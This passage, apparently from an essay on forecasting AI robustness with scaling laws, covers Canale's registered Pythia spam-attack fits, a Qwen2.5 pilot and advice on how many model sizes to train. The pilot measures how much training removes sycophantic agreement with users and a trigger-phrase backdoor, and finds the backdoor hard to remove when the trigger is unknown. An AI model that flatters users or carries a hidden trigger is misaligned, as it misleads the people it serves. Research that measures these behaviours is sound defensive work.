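Leaving out one model size at a time had little effect on the spam exponent, as did most changes to the analysis. Other registered choices, such as a target of 5% or 20%, a weaker test attack or a different way of counting parameters, gave exponents from 0.45 to 0.61. But these checks use nearly the whole range of sizes, and only leaving out the largest model tests an extrapolation.

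When Canale left out the largest model, both of that model's runs fell inside the 95% prediction interval. The test was easy to pass, though, because costs in these data scatter so much that the interval runs from roughly a quarter of the forecast to four times the forecast. The largest model is also only about twice the size of the next Pythia model down, a distance of 0.3 decades. Over that distance, an exponent of 0 means no change in cost, 0.6 means 1.5 times the cost, and 1 means twice the cost. The interval covers all three. The result counts against a sudden jump in cost at the largest size, but it can't confirm the exponent, and a forecast of no change would probably have passed too.

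A longer test would extrapolate to the largest model from the four smallest, whose fitted exponent is 0.25 (−0.37 to 0.87). The largest model has 2.6 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the fourth model's 124 million. Over that range, an exponent of 0.25 roughly doubles the cost, while 0.60 multiplies it by six. The ends of the interval would put the largest model's cost anywhere from a third of the fourth model's to 14 times as much, which is too wide a range for a useful forecast.

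The number of training rounds also complicates the comparison, because it fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. The attack used in training grew stronger over those rounds, so training exposed small models to strong attacks later. This is another reason to suspect that the exponent is too low.

### The Qwen2.5 pilot

In a second registered study, Canale did the training himself, using the same recipe at every size. He measured how much training it took to correct four kinds of behaviour in Qwen2.5 models. The main set of 67 runs took 68 GPU-hours. Only one of the four resembles an attack: the backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. The other three concern how models answer two-choice questions.

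| Behaviour | Sizes (billions) | Exponent | Interval for the verdict | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False answers | 0.5 to 72 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky attitudes | 0.5 to 72 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.5 to 72 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 0.5 to 14 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
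| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 0.5 to 14 | None | None | Undetermined |

A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples at every model size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes. The other four sizes would need more than 4,096 examples, but how many more is unknown, so no scaling exponent can be estimated. Leaving the failed runs out of the fit would have hidden these failures, which are the most important result.

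The results for sycophancy, or agreement with the user, show why the held-out model needs more than one training run. The single run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, more than a fit to the six smaller sizes had forecast, so the trend seemed to turn sharply upwards. Canale then trained two more copies at that size. Each needed only 128 to 256 examples, which was inside the forecast interval, so the apparent turn came from one unusual run. Because he had added the two runs after seeing the results, he kept the registered exponent of 0.89 as the main result and reported the new one, 0.83, beside it, though the verdict was undetermined with either.

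He also varied the smallest model size included in the fit. For false answers, the exponent was −0.05 over all sizes, 0.18 from 3 billion parameters up and 0.63 from 7 billion up. For risky attitudes, the exponents over the same ranges were 0.48, 0.71 and 0.59. His result on sums of power laws predicts slopes that rise with size. A forecast for a larger model should therefore not be based only on the exponent for the whole range, although the fits to the largest sizes are much less certain (0.07 to 1.19 for false answers).

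A fixed target can create part of a trend. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the target of 10%. When the target was changed to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and its verdict became undetermined. The fixed-target exponent is 0.09 rather than −0.05 when the runs are read the same way as for the halving target. The same problem would affect a study that measures how much training is needed to bring each model's ASR below 10%, if the large models start at 12%.

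Canale then registered a replication on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same code. The verdicts on false answers and risky attitudes were the same as before, but the one on risky attitudes depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

### How many models to train

The best general guidance comes from Choshen and colleagues, who collected the training losses of 485 language models from more than 40 families. For each family, they fitted a curve to the smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's loss near the end of its training. They made over 1,000 fits, varying the number of models, their sizes and how much of the training record they used.

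Choshen and colleagues conclude that "5 models is a safe bet" and that more are better, even if the extra ones are small. Including larger models usually helped, though not always, because the fit then had to extrapolate less far. One unusual model could spoil a forecast, as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia did. Leaving out each fitted model in turn did not reveal which one was unusual, but having enough other models to outweigh it helped. They therefore recommend training one model at each of many sizes rather than several copies at a few sizes.

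That advice applies to the models in the fit. The sycophancy result suggests training the held-out model more than once, since a single odd run can make the forecast look better or worse than it is. A group with money for eight training runs could train one model at each of six sizes, then train the largest twice more.

Distance also mattered in their data. In one experiment, they took the constants for model size from another model family and forecast the loss of OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from one smaller version at a time. The error was 37% from 8.7 billion parameters (1.3 decades away), 25% from 13 billion (1.1 decades) and 15% from 30 billion (0.8 decades). Longer forecasts could work with enough models. For Pythia, their forecasts were reliable even for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit (1.5 decades away).

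They consider an error of about 4% the best anyone should expect, because retraining the same model can change its loss by up to 3.5%. For an ASR of 20%, a 4% error is 0.8 percentage points. A test with 400 prompts has a margin of about 4 points, which is too wide to confirm a forecast that accurate. Five sizes should therefore count as a minimum for robustness. Canale also asks for at least five, spread over two orders of magnitude and trained with one recipe. By the half-width formula, even that design fixes an exponent to within 0.1 only if the points scatter by no more than 11%.

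*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) recommends at least two measurements along each dimension, such as model size and data, and at least as many measurements in total as the formula has constants. That minimum is enough to calculate a curve but leaves none for testing it. The paper also found that forecasts were poor when the models used for the fit were still close to their initial error rate. So if an attack succeeds almost every time against small models, testing more small models would add little, and a weaker attack would be more informative.

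Choshen and colleagues got much better forecasts by using losses recorded throughout training, except for roughly the first 10 billion tokens, instead of final losses alone. Their recommendation to do this is harder to apply to robustness. Developers of chat models usually add safety training at the end, so an earlier checkpoint is of little use for predicting the finished model's ASR. Checkpoints from one run also share whatever is unusual about that run.

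### Why fit a curve at all

Developers have to decide how to train a large model before they have it, and training several versions to compare them may cost too much. A researcher might prefer to report the measurements without a curve, because extrapolations can go wrong in so many ways. But someone who refuses to extrapolate still makes an unstated forecast, usually that the large model will behave like the small ones.

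Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, show how a forecast that only narrows the options can save money. They wanted to know how many times to repeat a small collection of valuable text in training. Using models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they shortlisted three of seven possible counts for each of two collections before training any model with 520 million parameters. Both shortlists contained the count that turned out best at 520 million, 0.8 decades beyond the fit. They also did better than shortlists of the three counts that had worked best at 80 million, by 0.21 and 0.66 in loss. Training only the shortlisted counts at 520 million would have cost about a third as much as training all seven, even with the small models included.

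On another collection, Wang and Kanamori used a curve fitted after the fact to predict the single best count at 520 million parameters. The curve predicted 4, but 8 was better. A curve doesn't have to be as accurate to produce a shortlist as it does to predict an exact value. Developers could use small models in the same way to drop the least promising defences, and test the rest at full size.

A forecast published in advance is useful even if it fails, provided it specifies the model, attack, prompts, judge and interval. The failure shows others where the trend changed or which run to repeat. In the sycophancy case, a failed forecast led Canale to do two more training runs, which showed that the unexpected result was a fluke. Without the forecast, he would have had less reason to suspect the original run.

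### Questions for any published fit

The last column applies the questions to Canale's spam fit.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Canale's spam fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many sizes, over how many decades? | At least five, over two | Eight, over 2.5 |
| Did the researchers fix the curve and the measure in advance? | Yes, in a dated public record | Yes |
| Did they train every size in the same way? | Yes | No, small models had more rounds |
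| Did they forecast the largest model without using it? | Yes | Yes |
| How far beyond the fit was it? | As far as the forecast they now make | 0.3 decades |
| How wide was the prediction interval? | Too narrow to include the plain guesses | About a factor of four either way |
| Did the curve beat a plain guess? | Yes, at several cut-offs | No comparison published |
| How many times did they train the held-out model? | More than once | Twice |
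| Do the smaller sizes alone give a similar exponent? | Yes, with a narrow interval | 0.25, from −0.37 to 0.87 |
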